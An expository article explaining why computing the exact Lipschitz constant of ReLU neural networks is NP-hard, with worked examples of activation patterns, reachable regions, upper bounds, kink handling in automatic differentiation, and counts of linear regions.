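# Why the global Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute: reachable activation patterns and NP-hardness

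## The Lipschitz constant of a network and the meaning of computational hardness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 from any starting point moves the output by at most 0.3. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Its Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive it is in the worst case, which matters because a small, well-chosen change to an image can cause a trained classifier to output the wrong label.

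Given a network's weights, we can quickly compute its output at any input. But Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing its Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Roughly, the common kind of network computes a function made of many flat pieces, each with its own slope, and the steepest piece may be very hard to find.

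### Networks and their slopes

The networks in question use the activation function ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which sends a number $z$ to $\max(0,z)$. A network with $\ell$ layers has weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_\ell$ and bias vectors $b_1,\dots,b_\ell$. Starting from the input $h_0=x$, it computes

$$z_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad h_i = \max(0, z_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,\ell-1,$$

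taking the maximum entry by entry, and then returns $f(x) = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$. Each entry of $z_i$ is the preactivation of one hidden unit. A unit with a positive preactivation is on and passes the number along with slope 1; a unit with a negative one is off and passes along nothing. Layers here count weight matrices, as they do for Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.

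The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ holds for all pairs of inputs, or equivalently

$$L(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The constant is global if $x$ and $y$ range over all of space, and local if they range over a stated set, such as a small ball around one image. For example, the one-input network $f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$ has slope 0 for $x<0$, slope 1 for $0<x<1$, and slope 2 for $x>1$. Its global constant is therefore 2, while its local constant over the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is 1. For a question about one image, the local constant is usually more useful, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds as typically too loose to be meaningful.

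In the example the constant could be read off the slopes, and the same works in general. A ReLU network has kinks where a preactivation passes through zero, and at a kink it may have no derivative. By Rademacher's theorem this does little harm: a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point, the exceptions forming a set of volume zero. Write $J_f(x)$ for the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Then

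$$L(f) = \sup_x \|J_f(x)\|,$$

where $x$ runs over the points at which the Jacobian exists and $\|J_f(x)\|$ is its operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector.

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest operator norm among the matrices of its affine pieces. The line segment from $x$ to $y$ crosses finitely many regions on which the network is affine. In each region, the output changes by at most the operator norm of that region's matrix times the length of the segment inside it. Summing over the regions bounds the total change by the largest norm times the distance from $x$ to $y$. A short step inside the region with the largest norm, in the direction its matrix stretches most, attains this bound.

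The straight line between two inputs has to stay inside the set of admissible inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, state the equality for any open set, but it can fail if the set is not convex. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, add the condition that the set be convex. For example, suppose a network climbs from 0 to 1 between $x=1$ and $x=1.1$ and is level elsewhere. If the set excludes the interval $[1, 1.1]$, every remaining slope is 0, yet two inputs just either side of the gap still give a ratio of output change to input change of nearly 10. The equality does hold for the local constants that people usually want, because these are defined over boxes or balls, which are convex.

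Software can also compute the wrong slope. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard library for computing derivatives automatically, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so returns 2 at $x=0$. A search for the steepest slope that used this value would return twice the correct answer. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that such errors are exceptional, because the networks that fail their sufficient condition for correct derivatives fill zero volume in the space of possible weights.

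### The choice of norm

The Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure distance, which we haven't specified yet. For example, the linear function $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$ has slope vector $(3,4)$. How much can its output change when the input changes by 1?

| Norm on the input | Meaning of "a change of size 1" | Worst direction | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | the changes in the two coordinates add up to 1 | $(0,1)$ | 4 |
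| $L_2$ (Euclidean) | a step of ordinary length 1 | $(0.6,0.8)$ | 5 |
| $L_\infty$ | each coordinate may change by up to 1 | $(1,1)$ | 7 |

The numbers 4, 5 and 7 are norms of the vector $(3,4)$: its largest entry, its Euclidean length and the sum of its entries. Each of these norms is the dual of the norm used on the input. The dual of a norm $\|\cdot\|$ maps a slope vector $a$ to $\max_{\|v\|\le 1} a^\top v$, and the dual of the $L_p$ norm is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$. The Lipschitz constant of a network with a single output is therefore the largest dual norm of any of its slope vectors. The dual norm is the operator norm of a matrix with one row. With several outputs and Euclidean distance on both sides, the operator norm is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which standard numerical methods compute efficiently.

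Measuring one piece takes little computation in these cases, but the norm affects how hard it is to find the steepest one. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the Lipschitz constant of these networks when the input norm is $L_1$, but the problem is NP-hard under the Euclidean norm, even with just two layers.

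### What people want the number for

The most direct use is a robustness certificate, a proof that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier prefers label $c$ to label $j$ at the input $x_0$, and let $g=f_c-f_j$ be the difference of the two scores. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$g(x) \ge g(x_0) - L\,\|x-x_0\|,$$

which stays positive as long as $\|x-x_0\| < g(x_0)/L$. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can make $j$ overtake $c$. Running the argument against every rival label gives a radius within which the decision is certain.

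Control engineers also use the Lipschitz constant to check whether a system stays stable under a neural network controller. Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every time step, which can be too slow for small hardware, so engineers train a ReLU network to imitate them. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for the system to stay stable under the imitation, using quantities that include a Lipschitz constant. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) exactly computes the largest error of the imitation and the Lipschitz constant of that error, for the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms. The constant also matters for networks that predict a system's next state from its present one. If it is at most 1, applying the network repeatedly never increases the distance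 between two trajectories. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give this stability as a reason to constrain the constant during training.

In learning theory, the constant appears in generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. This link is looser than the other two. Kuang and colleagues write that the global constant relates to generalisation and robustness "at least in principle", and their caution seems right, since a worst-case slope far from any realistic input need not affect typical performance.

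Overestimating the Lipschitz constant leaves a certificate valid, but underestimating it can make the certificate false. In the earlier example, the margin is 2 and the true constant is 10. An upper bound of 40 certifies a radius of 0.05, which is valid but smaller than it could be. An estimate of 5 gives a radius of 0.4, and an input within that radius may well change the label. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives one quickly, though it is often loose.

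Sampling gives a lower bound, because the largest slope among the sampled inputs cannot exceed the true constant, though it may be well below it. Scaman and Virmaux compared search methods on a ten-layer network with two inputs. Evaluating the slope at the dataset's points gave a lower bound of 10.04, simulated annealing (a randomised search) gave 5.77, and a grid search over the plane gave 17.1. Grid search is practical for about five inputs or fewer. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, ten grid values per pixel would require $10^{784}$ points.

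CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), samples gradient norms in a ball around an input and extrapolates to their maximum by fitting an extreme-value distribution. Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A network can be nearly flat at almost every sampled point but steep in a small region between them, and CLEVER then overestimates its robustness. Such estimates can still help compare networks, but they cannot guarantee robustness.

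### What "NP-hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the running time of an algorithm must grow with the size of its input. The size of a network is the number of bits needed to write down all its weights, which we assume are rational numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. An exponential running time like $2^n$ grows much faster, doubling each time $n$ increases by one.

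The theory of computational hardness mostly deals with yes/no questions. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, ask whether the Lipschitz constant is at least a given threshold. Little is lost in this form, because anyone who can answer the question quickly can also approximate the constant quickly. Each answer halves the interval that contains the constant, so twenty answers shrink it about a millionfold.

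P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find it quickly. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

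The standard example is 3SAT. An instance consists of variables that can be true or false, together with a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or":

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d).$$

The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. Here, setting $a$ and $c$ to true and $d$ to false does. Those values are the certificate, and checking them takes one pass through the clauses. Trying every combination of values for $n$ variables takes up to $2^n$ attempts. With 100 variables and a billion attempts per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer algorithms are much faster on many formulas, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time on all of them.

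The Lipschitz question can have certificates of the same kind. The networks that Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana study have the form $f(x)=\sum_r \max(0,a_r^\top x)$, and their Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the $a_r$. A list of 0s and 1s that selects vectors whose sum has length at least $L$ certifies that the constant is at least $L$, and one can check it by adding the selected vectors and comparing the squared length with $L^2$. A safety guarantee requires certifying that the constant is below $L$, which would mean ruling out every selection, and no short certificate for that is known.

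A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Suppose a reduction turned any 3SAT formula into a network whose Lipschitz constant reached a certain threshold exactly when the formula had a solution. A fast algorithm for Lipschitz constants would then give a fast algorithm for 3SAT, which would translate the formula, compute the network's constant, and compare it with the threshold. To show that the Lipschitz problem is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into it, not the reverse.

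A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem, such as 3SAT, to it. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces from MAX-2SAT, the problem of finding how many two-variable clauses can hold at once, and builds a network with a single input. The network's stacked layers fold the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ pieces, as many as there are ways to set $n$ variables. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. More precise claims about running time assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that no algorithm solves 3SAT on $n$ variables in subexponential time, $2^{o(n)}$.

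NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks of a given kind. It rules out a single algorithm that is exact and fast on every such network. Many individual networks are still easy, and the networks people train need not resemble the ones constructed in a hardness reduction. Jordan and Dimakis's exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They note that the solvers it relies on usually finish much sooner, but they do not expect the algorithm to scale to the largest image classifiers.

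NP-hardness is also a claim about how computation time grows with network size. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial time limit, any exact algorithm will exceed the limit on some networks. NP-hardness does not specify how long the computation takes for a particular network. Any single network has finitely many pieces, so a computer with enough time can find its constant.

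## The largest slope is a maximum over reachable patterns

The weights of a ReLU network alone give a formula for the matrix of every affine piece that could occur. The weights and biases together determine which of these pieces do occur, but this is much harder to work out.

### One matrix for each activation pattern

At a given input, every hidden unit is either on or off. Writing 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off gives the activation pattern of the input, which we call $\sigma$. A preactivation of exactly zero counts as off. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with the 0s and 1s of layer $i$ along its diagonal. ReLU keeps the positive entries of $z_i$ and replaces the rest with zero, and multiplying by $D_i$ does the same, so $h_i = D_i z_i$. Substituting this into each layer in turn gives

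$$f(x) = W_\ell D_{\ell-1}\bigl(W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{\ell-1}\bigr)+b_\ell .$$

Inputs with the same pattern share the same matrices $D_i$. On the set of all such inputs, called an activation region, the network is therefore affine, and the matrix that multiplies $x$ is

$$J_\sigma = W_\ell D_{\ell-1}W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W_1 .$$

For a two-layer network with one output, $f(x)=\sum_r c_r\max(0,a_r^\top x+b_r)$, the formula for the slope vector reduces to the sum of $c_r a_r$ over the units that are on.

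Each activation region is convex. The first layer's preactivations are affine in $x$, so their signs amount to linear inequalities. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's preactivations are affine too, and so on through the network. A convex set with no interior lies inside a hyperplane and has zero volume. There are only finitely many patterns, so the regions with interior cover all of space except a set of volume zero, and

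$$L(f)=\max_{\sigma\ \text{reachable}}\|J_\sigma\| ,$$

where a pattern counts as reachable if it holds on a region with interior. For a local constant, that region must lie within the admissible inputs.

With $n$ hidden units there are $2^n$ lists of 0s and 1s. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes finding the steepest slope by examining "all the possible activation patterns", but rules out brute force because their number grows exponentially. The search must include only possible patterns, meaning lists that some input produces, because a list that no input produces can have a steeper slope than any the network has.

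A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x).$$

Unit A computes $\max(0,x)$ and unit B computes $\max(0,-x)$. For positive $x$, only A is on and the slope is 1. For negative $x$, only B is on and $f(x)=x/2$, so the slope is ½. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. The weight matrices are $W_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(1,-\tfrac12)$, and the formula assigns a slope to each of the four patterns. The last two columns of the table give the inputs that produce each pattern, for this network and for one with the same weights but both biases equal to 1.

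| A | B | Slope | $\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x)$ | $\max(0,x+1)-\tfrac12\max(0,1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.5 | none | $-1<x<1$ |
| on | off | 1 | $x>0$ | $x\ge 1$ |
| off | on | 0.5 | $x<0$ | $x\le -1$ |
| off | off | 0 | only $x=0$ | none |

In the original network, the two units can't both be on, because $x$ would have to be positive and negative at once. The formula gives a slope of 1.5 for this pattern, but no piece of the function has that slope.

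### Two upper bounds

We call the largest slope over every list of 0s and 1s, reachable or not, the all-patterns bound. It can't be smaller than the true constant, because it is a maximum over a larger set. In the example it is 1.5. Scaman and Virmaux derive it from the chain-rule formula for the Jacobian by ignoring how the hidden units' slopes depend on the input. They let each slope take any value between 0 and 1, which also covers smooth activation functions.

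For ReLU, allowing these intermediate values does not raise the maximum. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) proves a version of this with a short convexity argument. If we fix the slope of every unit but one, the product of matrices is an affine function of the remaining slope, so its norm is a convex function of that slope. A convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 is largest at one of the endpoints, so we can move that slope to 0 or 1 without lowering the norm, and then do the same for each of the other units.

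The product bound is looser still. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and each $D_i$ has norm at most 1, because setting some coordinates of a vector to zero cannot make it longer. Together these give

$$L(f)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma\in\{0,1\}^n}\|J_\sigma\|\;\le\;\|W_\ell\|\,\|W_{\ell-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\| .$$

For the running example, $\|W_1\|=\sqrt2$ and $\|W_2\|=\sqrt{1.25}$, so the product bound is $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.58. The three quantities are 1, 1.5 and 1.58.

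Reachability accounts for the gap between 1 and 1.5, while misalignment between the weight matrices accounts for the gap between 1.5 and 1.58. The matrix $W_1$ maps a unit step in the input to the vector $(1,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. The matrix $W_2$ stretches most along the direction $(1,-\tfrac12)$, and it would map a vector of length $\sqrt2$ in that direction to 1.58. But $(1,-1)$ points about 18 degrees away from that direction, so $W_2$ maps it to only 1.5. Switching units on and off can delete coordinates of a vector but cannot rotate it freely. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product bound is exact only if each activation layer carries the direction that one weight matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In practice these directions tend to be misaligned. A later section covers how loose the two bounds can become in general.

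### The same weights with different biases

Biases do not appear in the formula for $J_\sigma$. They affect the Lipschitz constant only by determining which patterns are reachable. The second network in the table, $\max(0,x+1)-\tfrac12\max(0,1-x)$, has the same weights, all-patterns bound and product bound as the first, but both its units are on between $-1$ and 1, so its constant is 1.5. Restricting the inputs can also change which patterns are reachable. If this network only receives inputs between 1 and 3, unit B is off throughout and the local constant is 1.

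More generally, give both units the same bias $b$:

$$f_b(x)=\max(0,x+b)-\tfrac12\max(0,b-x).$$

A is on when $x>-b$ and B is on when $x<b$. Both are on between $-b$ and $b$, an interval that exists only if $b$ is positive. The constant is therefore 1.5 for every positive $b$ and 1 for every other $b$, so it jumps at $b=0$ even though the function changes smoothly. With $b=0.001$, no output differs from the original network's by more than 0.001, but the slope is 1.5 on an interval of length 0.002. Rounding that bias to zero would lower the Lipschitz constant from 1.5 to 1 while barely changing the network's outputs.

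The effect grows with the number of units. Kuang and colleagues study a network with one input and an even number $d$ of hidden units, whose outputs enter with alternating signs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(-1)^i\max(0,x+b_i).$$

Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt d$, so the product bound is $d$. If every bias is 1, all the units switch on at the same point and their contributions cancel. The only reachable patterns are "all on" and "all off", both with slope 0, and the function is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, the units with a minus sign switch on at $x=-1$ and those with a plus sign at $x=1$. Between these points, the slope is $-d/2$. With 100 hidden units, changing only the biases therefore raises the true constant from 0 to 50. In both cases, the product bound is 100 and the all-patterns bound is 50, because the latter includes the pattern where only the units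 of one sign are on, even if no input reaches it.

Kuang and colleagues compare this to interference. The biases determine whether the steep parts of different units fall in the same place and cancel, or fall in different places and don't cancel. This also happens with smooth activation functions. Their example is $m(\tanh x-\tanh(x+t))$, which uses $m$ pairs of tanh units, with the shift $t$ as a bias. The product bound is $2m$ for every $t$, but the true constant is 0 at $t=0$ and at least $0.58m$ at $t=1$.

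In these examples, all the units sit in one layer. With more layers, an earlier unit can prevent a later one from ever switching on. Kuang and colleagues give the chain

$$f(x)=\max\bigl(0,\,-1000\max(0,1000x)\bigr).$$

The inner unit's output is never negative, so the outer unit's preactivation is never positive. The outer unit is therefore off for every input, and the function is zero everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its product bound is $1000\times1000 = 1{,}000{,}000$. The all-patterns bound is the same, because the pattern with both units on has slope $-1{,}000{,}000$. The ratio of either bound to the true constant is undefined because the true constant is zero.

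A unit like the outer one is known as a dead neuron. It ignores the network's input and has zero gradient, so training without regularisation (an added penalty on the weights) never changes its weights. The chain is also one small bias away from being extremely steep. If we add a positive number $\varepsilon$ to the outer preactivation, we get

$$\max\bigl(0,\,\varepsilon-1000\max(0,1000x)\bigr),$$

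which equals $\varepsilon$ for negative $x$, falls to zero as $x$ goes from 0 to $\varepsilon/1{,}000{,}000$, and stays there. On that tiny interval both units are on, and the Lipschitz constant is a million. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ the interval is a billionth of a unit long.

The outer unit could also take its input from a large network. Kuang and colleagues build a unit whose output falls with slope one million as an earlier unit's value $z$ rises through a chosen range, and is level when $z$ is outside it. If the network's output depends on this unit alone, the network is a million times as steep as $z$ wherever $z$ passes through that range, and flat everywhere if $z$ never enters it. Even a very rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant then requires knowing which values the earlier layers can produce.

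### Slopes at kinks

At $x=0$ in the running example, both preactivations are zero. The formula needs each unit to be on or off, but ReLU has no derivative at zero, so either choice seems defensible. Turning both units on would give a slope of 1.5, which the function has nowhere. Turning both off doesn't work in general either, since it gave the wrong slope of 2 in Jordan and Dimakis's version of the identity function. This is why a pattern's slope counts only if the pattern holds on a region with interior.

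PyTorch's choice of 0 for the slope at the kink is only a convention. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) reports that TensorFlow makes the same choice and that any other number would also be acceptable. In the running example, both libraries would return 0 at $x=0$, a slope that neither region has. This does not affect a search for the largest slope, because the largest slope is greater than 0. If the convention set the slope at the kink to 1 instead, the software would return 1.5.

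The error can be as large as one likes. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) rewrites ReLU as

$$\max(0,x)+s\bigl(\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)+x\bigr).$$

The bracket is zero for every $x$, so this is ReLU for any $s$. But if the software sets the slope of each maximum at zero to 0, only the last $x$ in the bracket contributes to the derivative at $x = 0$, and the software returns $s$. If $s$ is a million, the function still has Lipschitz constant 1, but the reported slope is a million. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) attributes the problem to automatic differentiation working on programs rather than functions, so two programs that compute the same function can give different derivatives.

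A computer can land exactly on a kink. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* records a training run in which, at iteration 65, the software had to evaluate the slope at exactly zero. An optimiser searching for the steepest slope is even more likely to reach such a point, because it moves to wherever the reported slope is largest.

Jordan and Dimakis handle kinks with Frank Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At any point, this is the set of all limits of Jacobians taken at differentiable points approaching that point, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At $x=0$ in the running example, the limits are ½ from the left and 1 from the right, so the generalised Jacobian is the interval from ½ to 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any matrix in any generalised Jacobian. Including kinks does not raise this maximum. Because the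 norm is convex, the norm of a weighted average of Jacobians cannot exceed the largest of their norms, and each of those Jacobians belongs to a neighbouring region.

The chain rule can return more than this. If it may assign units A and B any slopes $s_A$ and $s_B$ from 0 to 1 at their kinks, its possible answers at $x=0$ are $s_A+\tfrac12 s_B$, which fill the interval from 0 to 1.5. This treats the two slopes as independent, but in the actual function A switches on exactly where B switches off, so nearby inputs never have both on.

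Jordan and Dimakis therefore look for a condition that rules out such coincidences. In a network with two inputs, the points in input space where a given unit's preactivation is zero typically form a line if the unit is in the first layer and a bent line if it is deeper. Two such lines may cross at a point, but three should not pass through the same point. In general, for a network with $d$ inputs, the points where $k$ chosen units all have zero preactivation must form a finite union of polytopes (flat-sided sets) of dimension $d-k$, and there must be no such points when $k$ exceeds $d$. A network is in general position if this holds for every choice of units.

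If two lines cross in the plane, four regions meet at the crossing, one for each way of turning the two units on or off. If three lines pass through one point, only six regions meet there, although three units have eight patterns. At least two of those patterns therefore hold on no region next to the point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this cannot happen in general position. A point where exactly $k$ preactivations vanish touches $2^k$ regions, so every choice of on and off at the point also holds on a region next to it. The proof adds the units one at a time, with the deepest last, and shows that each new zero set cuts through all the regions that already meet at the point. The set of chain-rule answers is therefore exactly the generalised Jacobian.

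Almost all networks satisfy the condition. To see why, suppose we add one unit to a network in general position. The new network can violate the condition only if the added unit's zero set lines up with one of the finitely many flat pieces formed by the old units' zero sets. Changing the new unit's bias shifts its zero set, and only exceptional bias values line it up with one of these pieces. In the running example, A and B both vanish at $x=0$, which general position rules out for a network with one input. Any nonzero $b$ in $f_b$ separates the two kinks and restores the condition.

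Networks without biases can be exceptions to "almost all". When every bias is zero, all the preactivations are zero at the origin, so a network with more hidden units than inputs is never in general position, whatever its weights. This case matters because Scaman and Virmaux state their hardness theorem for networks without biases.

Sbihi and colleagues show how the kinks affect an optimisation problem that searches over inputs and patterns together. They require each preactivation to agree with its unit's entry in the pattern, and compare a strict and a non-strict version of this requirement. In the strict version, a unit that is on must have a positive preactivation and a unit that is off must have a negative one. Every pattern found this way holds on an open region, so the result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The non-strict version also allows zero in both cases, so the search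 includes patterns that hold only at a kink, and the result is an upper bound. For the running example, the two bounds are 1 and 1.5. In general position, both equal the true constant.

If a network has no biases and the origin is an admissible input, allowing zero pre-activations reduces the upper bound to the all-patterns bound, because the origin is consistent with every list of 0s and 1s. Strict inequalities avoid this. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses them in its exact algorithm so that, once the state of every unit is settled, the derivative exists at every point that satisfies the constraints.

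Strict inequalities can also miss part of the input space, as the dead-unit chain shows. For every negative $x$, the outer unit's preactivation is exactly zero, so strict inequalities exclude half of the line. This doesn't affect the maximum here because the slope on that half is 0, but another network could have its steepest piece in the excluded part. Sbihi and colleagues prove that the strict version gives the true constant if the set of inputs where some preactivation is zero has no volume. Counting zero as off and requiring the region to have interior makes the formula for $L(f)$ correct without this condition.

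Optimisation software also has trouble with strict inequalities, so Sbihi and colleagues replace "greater than zero" with "at least some margin". A small enough margin gives the same answer as the strict version, but one that is too large can miss a steep region. For example, in $\max(0,x+1)-\tfrac12\max(0,1-x)$, the two preactivations always add to 2. If we require each active unit's preactivation to be at least 1, the search still finds the slope 1.5 at $x=0$. With a slightly larger margin, it finds only 1. For bias-free networks over all of space, any margin works, because multiplying the input by a large number scales every preactivation equally and leaves the pattern unchanged.

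## One pattern is easy to check, but there are too many

We can decide in polynomial time whether any input produces a given complete list of 0s and 1s, using linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. If there were only a few lists, we could check each one, compute the slopes for the reachable ones and take the largest slope.

### Testing one pattern

Once we fix the state of every hidden unit, each preactivation is, as before, an affine function of the input. In the first two layers, these functions are the entries of

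$$z_1=W_1x+b_1,\qquad z_2=W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

and we write $g_r(x)$ for the function that belongs to unit $r$. The pattern $\sigma$ holds at exactly those inputs where

$$g_r(x)>0 \ \text{ if } \sigma_r=1,\qquad g_r(x)\le 0\ \text{ if } \sigma_r=0 .$$

These formulas use the assumed states, which may differ from the network's actual states. But the first layer's formulas involve no assumption. If $x$ satisfies the first layer's inequalities, the assumed $D_1$ is the true one, so the second layer's formulas give the true preactivations. The same argument applies to each subsequent layer in turn.

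Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a three-layer network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and no biases. Units 1 to 3 have preactivations $x$, $y$ and $-y$. If $h_1,h_2,h_3$ are their outputs, units 4 to 6 have preactivations $-h_1+h_2-h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The network returns $h_4-h_5+h_6$. For the pattern 110110, the inequalities are

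$$x>0,\quad y>0,\quad -y\le 0,\quad y-x>0,\quad y>0,\quad 0\le 0,$$

which reduce to $0<x<y$. On that region the output is $(y-x)-y=-x$.

The pattern 101101 requires, among other things, $x>0$, $-y>0$ and $y-x>0$. The left-hand sides add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and no input produces this pattern. Of the 64 possible lists, only seven are reachable by any input:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
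|---|---|---|
| 110110 | $x>0,\ y>x$ | $-x$ |
| 110010 | $x>0,\ 0<y\le x$ | $-y$ |
| 101001 | $x>0,\ y<0$ | $-y$ |
| 001001 | $x\le0,\ y<0$ | $-y$ |
| 010110 | $x\le0,\ y>0$ | $0$ |
| 100000 | $x>0,\ y=0$ | $0$ |
| 000000 | $x\le0,\ y=0$ | $0$ |

The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. The all-patterns bound is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, because the list 111100 has slope vector $(-1,2)$. No input produces that list, since $y$ and $-y$ would both have to be positive.

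The last two patterns in the table hold only on half-lines, so their slopes don't count. To test for a region with interior, we can require every preactivation to clear zero by a margin $t$ and then make the margin as large as possible:

$$\text{maximise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_r(x)\ge t \text{ (on)},\quad g_r(x)\le -t \text{ (off)},\quad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

Froese and colleagues use this linear program for networks with one hidden layer. The cap of 1 only keeps the answer finite. If the best $t$ is positive, some input satisfies every inequality strictly, and so does every point in a small ball around it. For 110110, the best value is $t=1$, reached at $(1,2)$. For 100000, units 2 and 3 require $y\le -t$ and $y\ge t$, so the best value is $t=0$. Because $t$ is a variable rather than a margin chosen in advance, the test can't miss a region for being too thin.

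In deeper layers, a preactivation can be constant under a given pattern. In the pattern 110110, for example, unit 6 has preactivation 0 for every $x$ and $y$ because the only unit that feeds it is off. Including its constraint in the linear program would force $t=0$ even though the region has interior. We can leave constant preactivations out of the program and check them separately, since a constant agrees with its assigned state either everywhere or nowhere.

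A linear program is quick to solve only if its numbers are reasonably short, and multiplying many weight matrices could make them very long. Stargalla and colleagues rule this out by bounding their length. If every numerator and denominator in the weights and biases fits in $B$ bits and no layer, including the input, is wider than $n$, then each coefficient in a network with $\ell$ layers needs at most $4\ell(n+1)^2B$ bits. The whole test therefore takes polynomial time.

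### Counting the patterns

In a network with one hidden layer, the inputs where a unit's preactivation is zero form a hyperplane, which is a point if the input space is one-dimensional, a line if it is two-dimensional, and a plane if it is three-dimensional. A layer of $n$ units gives $n$ hyperplanes, which divide the input space into pieces called activation regions.

Take two inputs and draw the lines one at a time. The $k$-th line crosses each of the $k-1$ earlier lines at most once. These crossings divide it into at most $k$ segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, $n$ lines therefore make at most $1+(1+2+\dots+n)$ regions. For 50 lines that is 1,276. In $d$ dimensions, each new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension $d-1$ that the earlier hyperplanes have cut into pieces, and the same reasoning gives

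$$\text{number of regions}\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

This formula is usually credited to Thomas Zaslavsky's work of 1975. As Hanin and Rolnick (2019) note in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, hyperplanes chosen at random attain it. For 50 hidden units, there are $2^{50}$ lists of 0s and 1s, or about $1.1\times10^{15}$. The number that can be reachable depends on the number of inputs:

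| Inputs | Most regions with 50 units | Share of all lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1 in 22 trillion |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1 in 880 billion |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 1 in 475 million |
| 10 | about 13 billion | 1 in 84,000 |
| 25 | about $6.3\times10^{14}$ | 56% |
| 50 or more | about $1.1\times10^{15}$ | all |

So with two inputs, almost every list is unreachable, and the reachable ones are few enough to check one by one. Without biases there are even fewer, because all 50 lines pass through the origin and cut the plane into at most 100 wedges.

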